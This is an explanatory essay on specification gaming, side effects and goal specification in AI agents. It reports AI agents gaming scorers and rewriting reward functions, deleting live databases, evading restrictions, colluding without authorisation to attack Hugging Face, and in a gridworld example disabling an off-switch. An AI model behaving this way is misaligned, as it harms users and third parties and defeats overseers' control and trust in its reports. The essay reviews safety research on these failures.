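*Task Success Is Not Enough* also included vague requests, such as one to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two. But here the researchers had told every model to ask a question if the request was ambiguous, so models that acted without asking disobeyed an instruction. They did this in 38.8 per cent of these runs, from 20.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. These cases make up a large part of the 15.2 per cent of runs overall that had unauthorised changes.

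### Agents that exploit the test

Most research on specification gaming in language models concerns interference with scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight environments and found that all of them exploited flaws in how their work was scored. It also compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. Telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment reduced gaming considerably but did not end it, and the remaining cases also broke an instruction.

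Some earlier results come from more artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, though nobody had trained them to do so. They did this in fewer than one per cent of cases, and further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. The review calls the finding worrying but cautions that such a series of environments may not arise naturally. It also questions how far a 2025 study of gaming in reasoning models applies outside the laboratory.

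Interference can be common enough to spoil a measurement of ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by looking for hidden tests or expected answers. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

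| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It added that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

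This is only indirect evidence about incomplete goals. It shows that capable agents find ways to score well that their evaluators did not intend. A person who asks for working software and gets a program that only passes the tests has not received what they asked for, but may have suffered no other damage.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Several failures have also happened outside experiments on side effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes what went wrong when staff used an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research,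 an AI safety organisation. Together with two database losses that Qu and colleagues mention, the cases fall out as follows:

| Incident | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups | Unmentioned harm |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a freeze on changes | Broken instruction |
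| OpenAI, public post | A model told to post its results only on Slack also posted them on a public site | Broken instruction |
| OpenAI, private solutions | A model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem | Interference with the scoring |
| OpenAI, stray actions | A model explored other machines without good reason, and issued a command that could have stopped unrelated work | Unmentioned harm |
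| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents broke into another company's systems to learn how a test scored them | Broken instruction and interference with the scoring |

The PocketOS case is the closest to an incomplete goal. According to Ji and colleagues, the user meant the agent to work only on the test system, but the instruction did not enforce this limit. The stray actions at OpenAI are similar but minor. They happened when OpenAI replayed earlier tasks with new safeguards, and the command that could have stopped other work never ran.

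The model made the public post under conflicting instructions. OpenAI had told it to use only Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to post their results on GitHub. It followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting around restrictions, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Neither the conflict nor the forgetting comes from a criterion missing from the goal, but the model's greater persistence would also make a missing criterion more dangerous.

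### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test's tasks, intending each to work in full isolation from the others. Each agent's instructions were to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, with a warning that any other method would count as a failure. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness, which OpenAI had not intended.

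About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate without OpenAI's authorisation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to make the scorer pass an impossible task. They could already produce the expected answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

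The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so a longer list of prohibitions probably would not have prevented it. Still, as in the earlier examples, the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product of pursuing a score that did not include the company's interests.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and they caught it making errors. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

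### Do more capable agents cause more harm?

Whether today's AI systems interfere with their scoring seems to depend on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that nobody could pass honestly, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined tasks that successive models appeared to have passed. On one set of 49, Claude Opus 4.7 had exploited the test in 24 per cent and the later Claude Fable 5 in 73 per cent. Most other comparisons also showed an increase, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper does not treat this trend as an intrinsic property of the models, because the rates also depend on how many exploitable flaws the tests have.

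*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite in long coding projects. It scored agents' programs on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests of ordinary use. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. These results are compatible if a stronger model is better both at cheating and at doing the work, because it can pass an impossible task only by cheating but has less need to cheat on a hard, feasible one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models in 21 games, found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another.

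Current tests show no clear rise in harms the goal did not mention as models become more capable. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task and did the harm in 72.0 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 56.2 per cent. The rates for the two OpenAI models were too close to tell apart. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal almost equally often (87.6 and 88.1 per cent), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Models of similar ability on a task can therefore differ greatly in their side effects, which suggests that developers have some control over those effects.

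Neither trend should be read as a forecast for superintelligence. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, and a person could easily have foreseen nearly all the harms in these studies, such as deleting the wrong file. The incidents do not show a trend either, because nobody has published how many comparable runs went well. The 700 agents at Hugging Face recruited and instructed one another, so they were not 700 independent failures. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent researchers would need to rerun the models and search their training data to find out how often such behaviour occurs.

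The benchmarks are also limited to harms that someone, or some model, has already described, because each needs a written test for the harm, or for the boundary of what the user allowed, before the agent starts work. People are more likely to discover plans that nobody had considered once a system is in use. This happened at OpenAI, where the long-running model failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured.

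## Can the AI work out the missing criteria for itself?

Three of the four coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested deleted the only copy of a set of passwords, yet the models behind them could probably have explained why that was a mistake. If you ask a current language model which of the surgery planner's options the hospital board would reject, it will very probably pick out turning away the two very ill patients, although the board's request mentions only waiting times. If a planner could reliably use that knowledge to work out from the short request what else the board cares about, and plan accordingly, nobody would need to write the full list of criteria.

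### Barnett's case from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI should accept that one part of their problem had turned out easier than they expected. He split the problem into two parts: producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an average human would, and getting an AI to care about maximizing it. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to providing the function, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users intended even when their words allowed something else.

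Barnett's argument needs an AI that states its judgements openly as well as understanding human values, because nobody can use what it knows if it lies or stays silent, as it might. GPT-4 stated its judgements openly, so Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether any given outcome was good or bad. Such a model could take over the scoring step in the planning loop. The planner would predict a plan's consequences and the model would rate them, so a plan that turned patients away would score badly even if nobody had forbidden it.

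Having the AI work out the missing criteria would also shorten what people have to write. Yudkowsky had argued that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, but a programmer can now write a few lines of code that ask a language model. The model still contains that complexity, which it learned from text. Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers didn't plan for this because they expected AI to master language only just before it matched humans in general, too late to help with specifying goals. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language ability like GPT-4's arriving so early.

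About a year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people who worried about AI around 2015 expected it to pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly and to the extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users mean them. The experiments with coding agents partly support him. When Qu and colleagues did not state a task's limits, agents still respected them in about four runs out of five, which a machine as literal as the Outcome Pump would not have done.

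Some writers have since gone further, arguing that computers could not take in human intentions until about 2022 and now can, so older arguments about AI risk need to be reconsidered. They call the problem tractable but not solved. Developers still have to choose good values, stop anything from overriding them, and make sure they hold up over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Users can still trick models into abandoning their values, and models sometimes fail without being tricked.

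### Knowing what people want and choosing by it

The main reply predates language models. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had argued that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also be too confused to become powerful. Bensinger answered in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Like Soares, he argued that an AI can understand people's intentions without acting on them. He added that by the time the AI could tell its programmers what goal they should have written, they would already have given it a different one.

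According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky thinks the AI in the dopamine case would understand people's protests and recognise that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but would still pursue it.

Programmers could try telling the AI to replace its goal once it understands what they meant. Bensinger objected that somebody has to code this instruction before the system can understand it. In 2013 he was imagining a starting program that understood no English. Language models have weakened his objection, because developers now start with a model that understands English well and train it further. But he also pointed out that understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee that the finished model will act on it, and this is still a problem. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued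 after writing that what they were doing was unethical.

Loosemore later described a different kind of AI, one that weighs thousands of weak constraints at once, much as people recognise a scene from many small clues. To put everyone on a drip, it would have to get most of those constraints wrong at the same time. A trained language model resembles this design more than it resembles a program that maximizes a single number. The design makes some absurd plans less likely, but the constraints are not independent safeguards if they all come from the same training. Another participant in these discussions suggested a useful test, which is whether an AI picks its plans with the same machinery it uses to understand people's values. If it does, there is little to worry about, but if it plans with separate machinery, it may understand those values and never use them.

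When Barnett published his post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is relevant to a larger argument about how much people must get a superintelligence to want. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine, but they aren't why it is hard to build.

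Barnett answered that a reliable scoring function would make that harder part easier too, because an AI would only have to care about the function's output. Yudkowsky responded that the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If people signal approval by pressing a button, the AI may find that drugging them, or building a robot to seize the button, produces the same signal. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can stay in control. He thinks judging a plan tends to be easier than producing one, and that people can use other AI tools to help.

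Someone else in the discussion pointed out that more knowledge makes every goal easier for an AI to represent, including the wrong ones. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being the one the AI learns. For an AI that knows little about people, the right goal, "what people want", might take 1,000 bits to describe, and a wrong one, "what people rate highly", might take 995. An AI that already has both concepts might need only 20 bits and 15. In both cases the wrong goal is 32 times (2⁵) as likely as the right one. These figures are invented, and the right goal could just as well have the shorter description. But the example shows why the knowledge that impressed Barnett doesn't by itself make the right goal more likely.

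Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument about modern training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect such training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards at the time but lead to disaster once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to the book, grants that this is a real concern but treats it as less worrying than they do.

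### What each side grants

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than its tone suggests:

| Question | Barnett | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Would a superintelligence know what people want? | Yes | Yes |
| Can language models say what people want? | Nearly as well as ordinary people | Soares does not dispute this |
| Are their answers good enough for a powerful planner to optimise? | They are on the way to a human standard, which should be enough | No, small flaws would lead to very different results |
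| Will an AI choose its plans by those answers? | Uncertain, as strong evidence is lacking | Nobody knows how to make it do so |

Barnett also says that he worded his post carelessly and that he doesn't dispute the Outcome Pump story as a story. Soares grants that people should probably describe a good outcome to a computer indirectly, by telling the AI where to look for their values instead of spelling them out. He would still rather point it at careful people than at a language model's picture of people, because small errors in the model's picture of how a person would reflect could grow, over a long chain of reasoning, into very different conclusions.

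An Arbital page that Barnett quotes had already described the indirect approach, suggesting that a rule for learning human values from evidence might be much shorter than a description of the values themselves. It added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule. Researchers have had more success with a smaller version of the problem, in which a robot infers what its designer was probably trying to achieve with a particular set of instructions.

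### A reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well where she tests it, but she never thought about lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes her reward function literally, it will drive straight in.

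People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the same way, a robot can consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. If she had cared about grass, she would probably have written a different reward, because there was grass in her tests. But wanting to avoid lava would not have changed what she wrote, because the tests had no lava.

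To turn this into mathematics, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a route by its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground. A reward is a list of weights, one for each feature. Let w be the weights Alice truly wants and w̃ the ones she writes down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in her test environment M when it follows w̃. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good results there:

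P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ is how much she truly values those routes, and β says how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w after the robot has seen w̃:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares the reward she chose with the alternatives.

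In an invented example, the robot in Alice's test environment can cross four squares of grass or six squares of dirt. Each step lowers a route's value to Alice by 1, and the robot thinks it equally likely that she doesn't mind grass or that each grass step lowers the value by 1 more. The grass route is worth −8 to her if she minds grass and −4 if she doesn't, while the dirt route is worth −6 either way. She can give the robot one of only two rewards, one that leads it over grass and one that keeps it on dirt, and β is 1. She would pick the dirt reward 88 per cent of the time if she minded grass and 12 per cent if she didn't. So when the robot sees that she picked the dirt reward, it becomes 88 per cent sure that she minds grass.

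Suppose the robot starts out thinking that a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 to her. Since the tests had no lava, all three values predict her choice of reward equally well. Each keeps its probability of one third, even though the reward she wrote gives lava a weight of 0. The robot therefore knows that it can't rely on the weight she gave lava.

That knowledge alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step scores −1, and the robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them on lava, or take an eight-step detour on dirt. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average score crosses the lava for −4 instead of taking the detour for −8. It also needs to be risk-averse. If it judges each route by the worst result it considers plausible, and lava could be worth −100, the lava route scores −104 and the detour −8, so it takes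 the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with risk-averse planning.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland and reports that its robot did substantially better than one that took its reward literally. In the harder tests, the designer had not given the robot any label for lava, so it had to detect from raw observations that the ground was unlike anything in training. The method also helped when sensors conflicted. Two sensors had always agreed during training, and the designer's reward happened to rely on one of them. When they disagreed, the literal robot followed that sensor, while the other robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

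A surgery planner built this way could reason that the board had hiring and pooling in mind when it asked for a shorter average wait. Under plans like those, a shorter average wait does mean patients do better. The request is therefore little evidence that the board would accept turning anyone away, and the planner should avoid turning anyone away or ask first.

But a planner needs a lot of information to reason like this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists three things the method takes as known: the reward the designer chose, the rewards she could have chosen, and how a robot behaves under each. The robot also has to know which situations she had in mind. Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it even in a grid world.

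Caution also becomes a greater handicap as the number of options grows. A robot that crosses familiar ground and occasionally meets lava can avoid the unfamiliar by taking a few extra steps. A superintelligent planner would be valuable largely because it could find plans its users had never considered, and nearly all of those would be unfamiliar in the way lava is to the robot. A cautious planner would have to ask about them or give them up.

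### Ratings and written principles

Developers of language models don't usually infer an explicit reward with a formula like this one. They start with a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which uses words like "harm" and "consent" in many contexts, and then train it further on examples and judgements of good behaviour. When OpenAI first did this on a large scale, in a model called InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model surely contained less knowledge, but its training had made it better at using that knowledge in the ways people wanted.

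In a related method called Constitutional AI, Anthropic writes principles in plain English and has the model use them to produce and judge its own training examples. Anthropic publishes the principles for its Claude models as a constitution. The document has become long, but it is still far shorter than a set of training examples covering the same ground, because the model fills in the gaps. The program Bostrom imagined could not have done this.

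What a model learns from an example also depends on how the developers frame it. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in programming exercises have later sabotaged unrelated work. When the developers said during training that loopholes were allowed, the models still exploited them but did not become malicious elsewhere. The reward favoured the same cheating in both cases, so the difference came from what the cheating implied about how the model was supposed to behave. This is a little like Alice's robot, which interprets her reward based on where she wrote it, although nobody designed language models to make that inference or can yet predict it well.

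### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

An AI that learns people's criteria from their actions has to decide which of those actions are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns R into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour, every reward function can be paired with a decision procedure that produces that behaviour, because the procedure can ignore the reward and always give the same output.

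Take a patient who keeps missing physiotherapy. Most people would say that she wants to recover and is forgetful or easily discouraged. But at least three much odder accounts fit everything she does:

- She wants nothing at all, and simply acts this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- She wants the opposite, and is so perfectly irrational that she always picks the action she likes least.

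Observing a person for longer won't tell the AI what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows how she would behave in every situation, so it can predict her perfectly, yet it still has no way to choose among the accounts of her goals that fit her behavior. They present this as a case of the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. An AI that acts on the wrong account can also do great damage. Whatever it does, under some reward function it can't rule out, it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

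Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. In this case, the odd accounts are among the simplest. Any full account of the patient has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and each of the three adds only a few symbols to that. The sensible account is longer, because it also has to say which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both her wishes and her way of deciding gives the same behaviour again at almost no extra length, so simplicity can't even tell a preference from its opposite. (As usual with such measures, someone could choose a programming language that made the sensible account short, and part of the argument relies on the language being a reasonable one.)

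Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't derive from observing them. People evidently share many of these already, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Inverse reward design also makes such an assumption, that Alice is good at writing rewards for situations she has considered. If she reliably makes the same mistake, such as rewarding whatever is easiest to measure, the robot will treat that mistake as a preference.

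Language models are better placed to work out what people want than an AI that only watches people act. They learn from text in which people apologise, give reasons and complain that they ate too much, so they pick up the ordinary assumptions people use to interpret behaviour. But the theorem still applies to how developers use that knowledge. Developers rely on normative assumptions that are sensible but don't come from the data, such as that a considered judgement is better evidence than an impulsive act, or that a rater's approval is a sign that an answer is good.

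### A good judge in front of a long queue

A learned evaluator, such as a reward model, is still a proxy for the intended goal. Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model eventually made the results worse.

How much an evaluator's mistakes matter depends on what share of the plans it judges are acceptable. Suppose it approves 99 per cent of acceptable plans and 1 per cent of unacceptable ones. If a planner sends it 10,000 plans, of which 100 are acceptable, it approves 99 acceptable plans and 99 unacceptable ones, so half of what it approves is unacceptable. If 9,900 of the 10,000 were acceptable, it would approve 9,801 acceptable plans and one unacceptable one.

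This gives some support to the optimists, because a language model that imitates people will mostly propose things that people might do. A planner that searches widely for high scores, or has been heavily trained to find them, may give the evaluator much worse proposals to judge. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky himself sets a low bar, counting an AI as a success if it very probably doesn't kill everybody. But human judgement has mostly dealt with proposals from other humans, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would handle plans that a superintelligence had selected to impress it.

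Human ratings also leave it unclear whether the evaluator should learn what people value or what they rate highly, because the two are the same for every plan the raters judge correctly. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could find out which of the two earns rewards by constructing a plan that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. If they rated it highly, the AI would have learned that a plan only has to look good to be rewarded. A surgery planner might learn this by accident, from board members who approved a plan after reading a summary that left out the two very ill patients.

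### Whose judgement?

An evaluator also has to learn from someone, and people disagree. In an exchange with Loosemore, one critic guessed that no more than about 70 per cent of people would agree without reservation on any given moral position. Thousands of weak constraints may together produce one answer about what a picture shows, because the clues in a picture are mostly consistent. But many of the constraints on a moral question conflict, and whoever sets their weights decides whose views prevail.

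Averaging the judgements can hide the harm that matters most. Suppose the ten surgery patients vote on each plan by whether it shortens their own wait. A plan that gives the very ill patients' theatre time to routine cases wins eight votes to two. An evaluator trained on many such votes would score the plan fairly well, and it would be an accurate model of its voters. Asking people to judge for everyone would probably help, but some would still prioritise the shortest total wait and others the sickest patients.

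For a limited task, the planner may not have to resolve this. Nearly everyone would reject falsifying the records or leaving two people to die, so it can rule out those plans whichever raters it learned from. If the board is split between two remaining plans, one of which makes eight patients wait slightly longer so that two can wait much less, the planner can ask the board to choose. An AI that pursued long-term goals on its own authority would have to settle many such disputes itself, including some that people have argued about for centuries.

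## Can side effects be limited without listing them?

A planner that has to infer what people value may infer it wrongly, so some researchers have looked for cautious rules that require less knowledge of those values. A house guest who leaves everything roughly as it was will avoid most complaints without knowing much about the host's tastes. An impact measure applies a similar idea to a planner through a general penalty on how much a plan changes the world or the agent's abilities. Users don't have to name each condition they want to protect, as they did with Weld and Etzioni's method. Another proposal keeps the goal but weakens the search, so that the planner picks from many fairly good plans of a familiar kind instead of taking the best one.

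### Vases and omelettes

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase in the shortest path, and an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither breakage can be undone, so a ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. A penalty is more flexible. At each step the agent receives r − β × d, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Breaking the vase saves only a few steps, so a modest penalty is enough to make the agent go around it, while the reward for the omelette outweighs a penalty of the same size.

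The simplest choice of d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the agent has put out of its own reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

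The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a room with ten squares and one vase has 20 states, because the agent can stand on any square with the vase whole or broken. Suppose R is 1 if any route exists and 0 if none does. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer reach the ten states with a whole vase, so d is 10/20, or 0.5. If it walks round the vase, d is 0.

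With two vases there are 40 states, and d is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. Each further vase broken adds half as much to d as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases, the tenth vase broken adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, which might correct this, though the weights would have to come from people. They also note that the exact calculation is impractical outside very small worlds, because it covers every pair of states.

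### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. In the form that Turner later used with larger worlds, the reward for action a in state s is

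R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is λ times the average change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Here is the vase again, with three auxiliary goals and invented figures. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

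| | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to put flowers in the vase | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ability to keep the floor clean | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Ability to reach the window | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Average change | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Task reward | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total if λ = 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

With λ at 1, the agent walks round the vase. If λ is below 0.5 it breaks the vase, and if λ is above 8 it stays where it is, because even the detour's penalty outweighs its reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know these thresholds start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

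The auxiliary goals need not include anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, reasoning that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine, for example, can't make any of the products it could have made. In one of their gridworlds (small worlds of squares), the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. Five random goals were enough to prevent this. The full method got the best result in all five gridworlds, while an agent without a penalty failed in three.

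### The SafeLife experiments

Those gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test and said that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells, and it can easily wreck green patterns that don't affect its score.

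Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the game screen into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. It had no obvious connection with green cells. The researchers compared the resulting agent with one that the same algorithm had trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to the agent with no penalty | Task reward, relative to the agent with no penalty |
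|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent with this penalty protected green cells better than the attainable-utility agent in the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world kept changing by itself, it usually earned no reward.

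These are good results for a method that was given no information about green patterns, but they varied a lot. On other sets of levels for the easy building task, the agent with default settings did just over half as much damage as the agent with no penalty, rather than 28 per cent. The method did surprisingly poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The penalty's weight also mattered, as in the vase example. A weight five times the default made the agent more cautious, and higher weights stopped it moving at all. In a post about the paper, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner was pleased that the method had scaled up but remained "somewhat pessimistic" about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

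### Compared with what?

Every impact measure compares the world with some baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. One obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left it alone. A surgery planner with this baseline would have a reason to obstruct other people's changes, such as the closure of an old ward.

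The penalty can avoid this problem by comparing the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this creates another problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. If the agent loses a point for each step of deviation and 18 steps remain, it loses 18 points by leaving the vase safe. It scores higher by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, as several versions did in the experiments. The same incentive would be much worse with patients. If the two very ill patients would have died without the planner, their survival is a lasting deviation. Once their operations have brought down the average wait, the planner could end the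 penalty by letting them die.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline, and it avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in their tests. The baseline has a weakness, though, because doing nothing can cause harm. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

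The formula can also under-penalise delayed effects. In another of Turner's gridworlds, the agent is about to be shut down but has two steps in which it can disable the off-switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, earning one point a step, and each later point is worth 0.4 per cent less than the one before, then staying on for ever is worth 250 points. The agent can get all 250 by disabling the switch now. If it does nothing now, it can still get 249, because it could disable the switch on the next step. The formula therefore penalises disabling the switch by 1 point, although doing so makes a difference of about 250. To correct this, the agent has to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option, which requires a good model of the world. With that correction, the agent did not disable the switch.

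The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the formula also penalises the agent for improvements people would welcome.

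### What other people can still do

An agent can leave its own options intact and still harm others. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. If the truck could clean up the oil at any time, relative reachability in its simplest form would not penalize it for leaving the oil there, because the truck could still reach every state.

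In earlier work, Klassen and colleagues gave the planner a list of other agents and the goals each might have. The planner looks for a plan that makes as few of those goals as possible unreachable. In the example, the truck still drives to the factory but cleans a few squares so that the animals can get past. A second version assumes the animals behave as usual and counts the goals they would then fail to reach. This suits animals that won't think of a way round the oil. A third minimises the number of facts the plan changes, whether or not anyone minds.

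This approach still requires a list, but it lists goals instead of harms and can be much shorter. For example, the goal "The beaver can reach the river" covers oil, fences, ditches and obstacles nobody has thought of. Klassen and colleagues wrote their lists by hand and suggest that planners could learn them from data.

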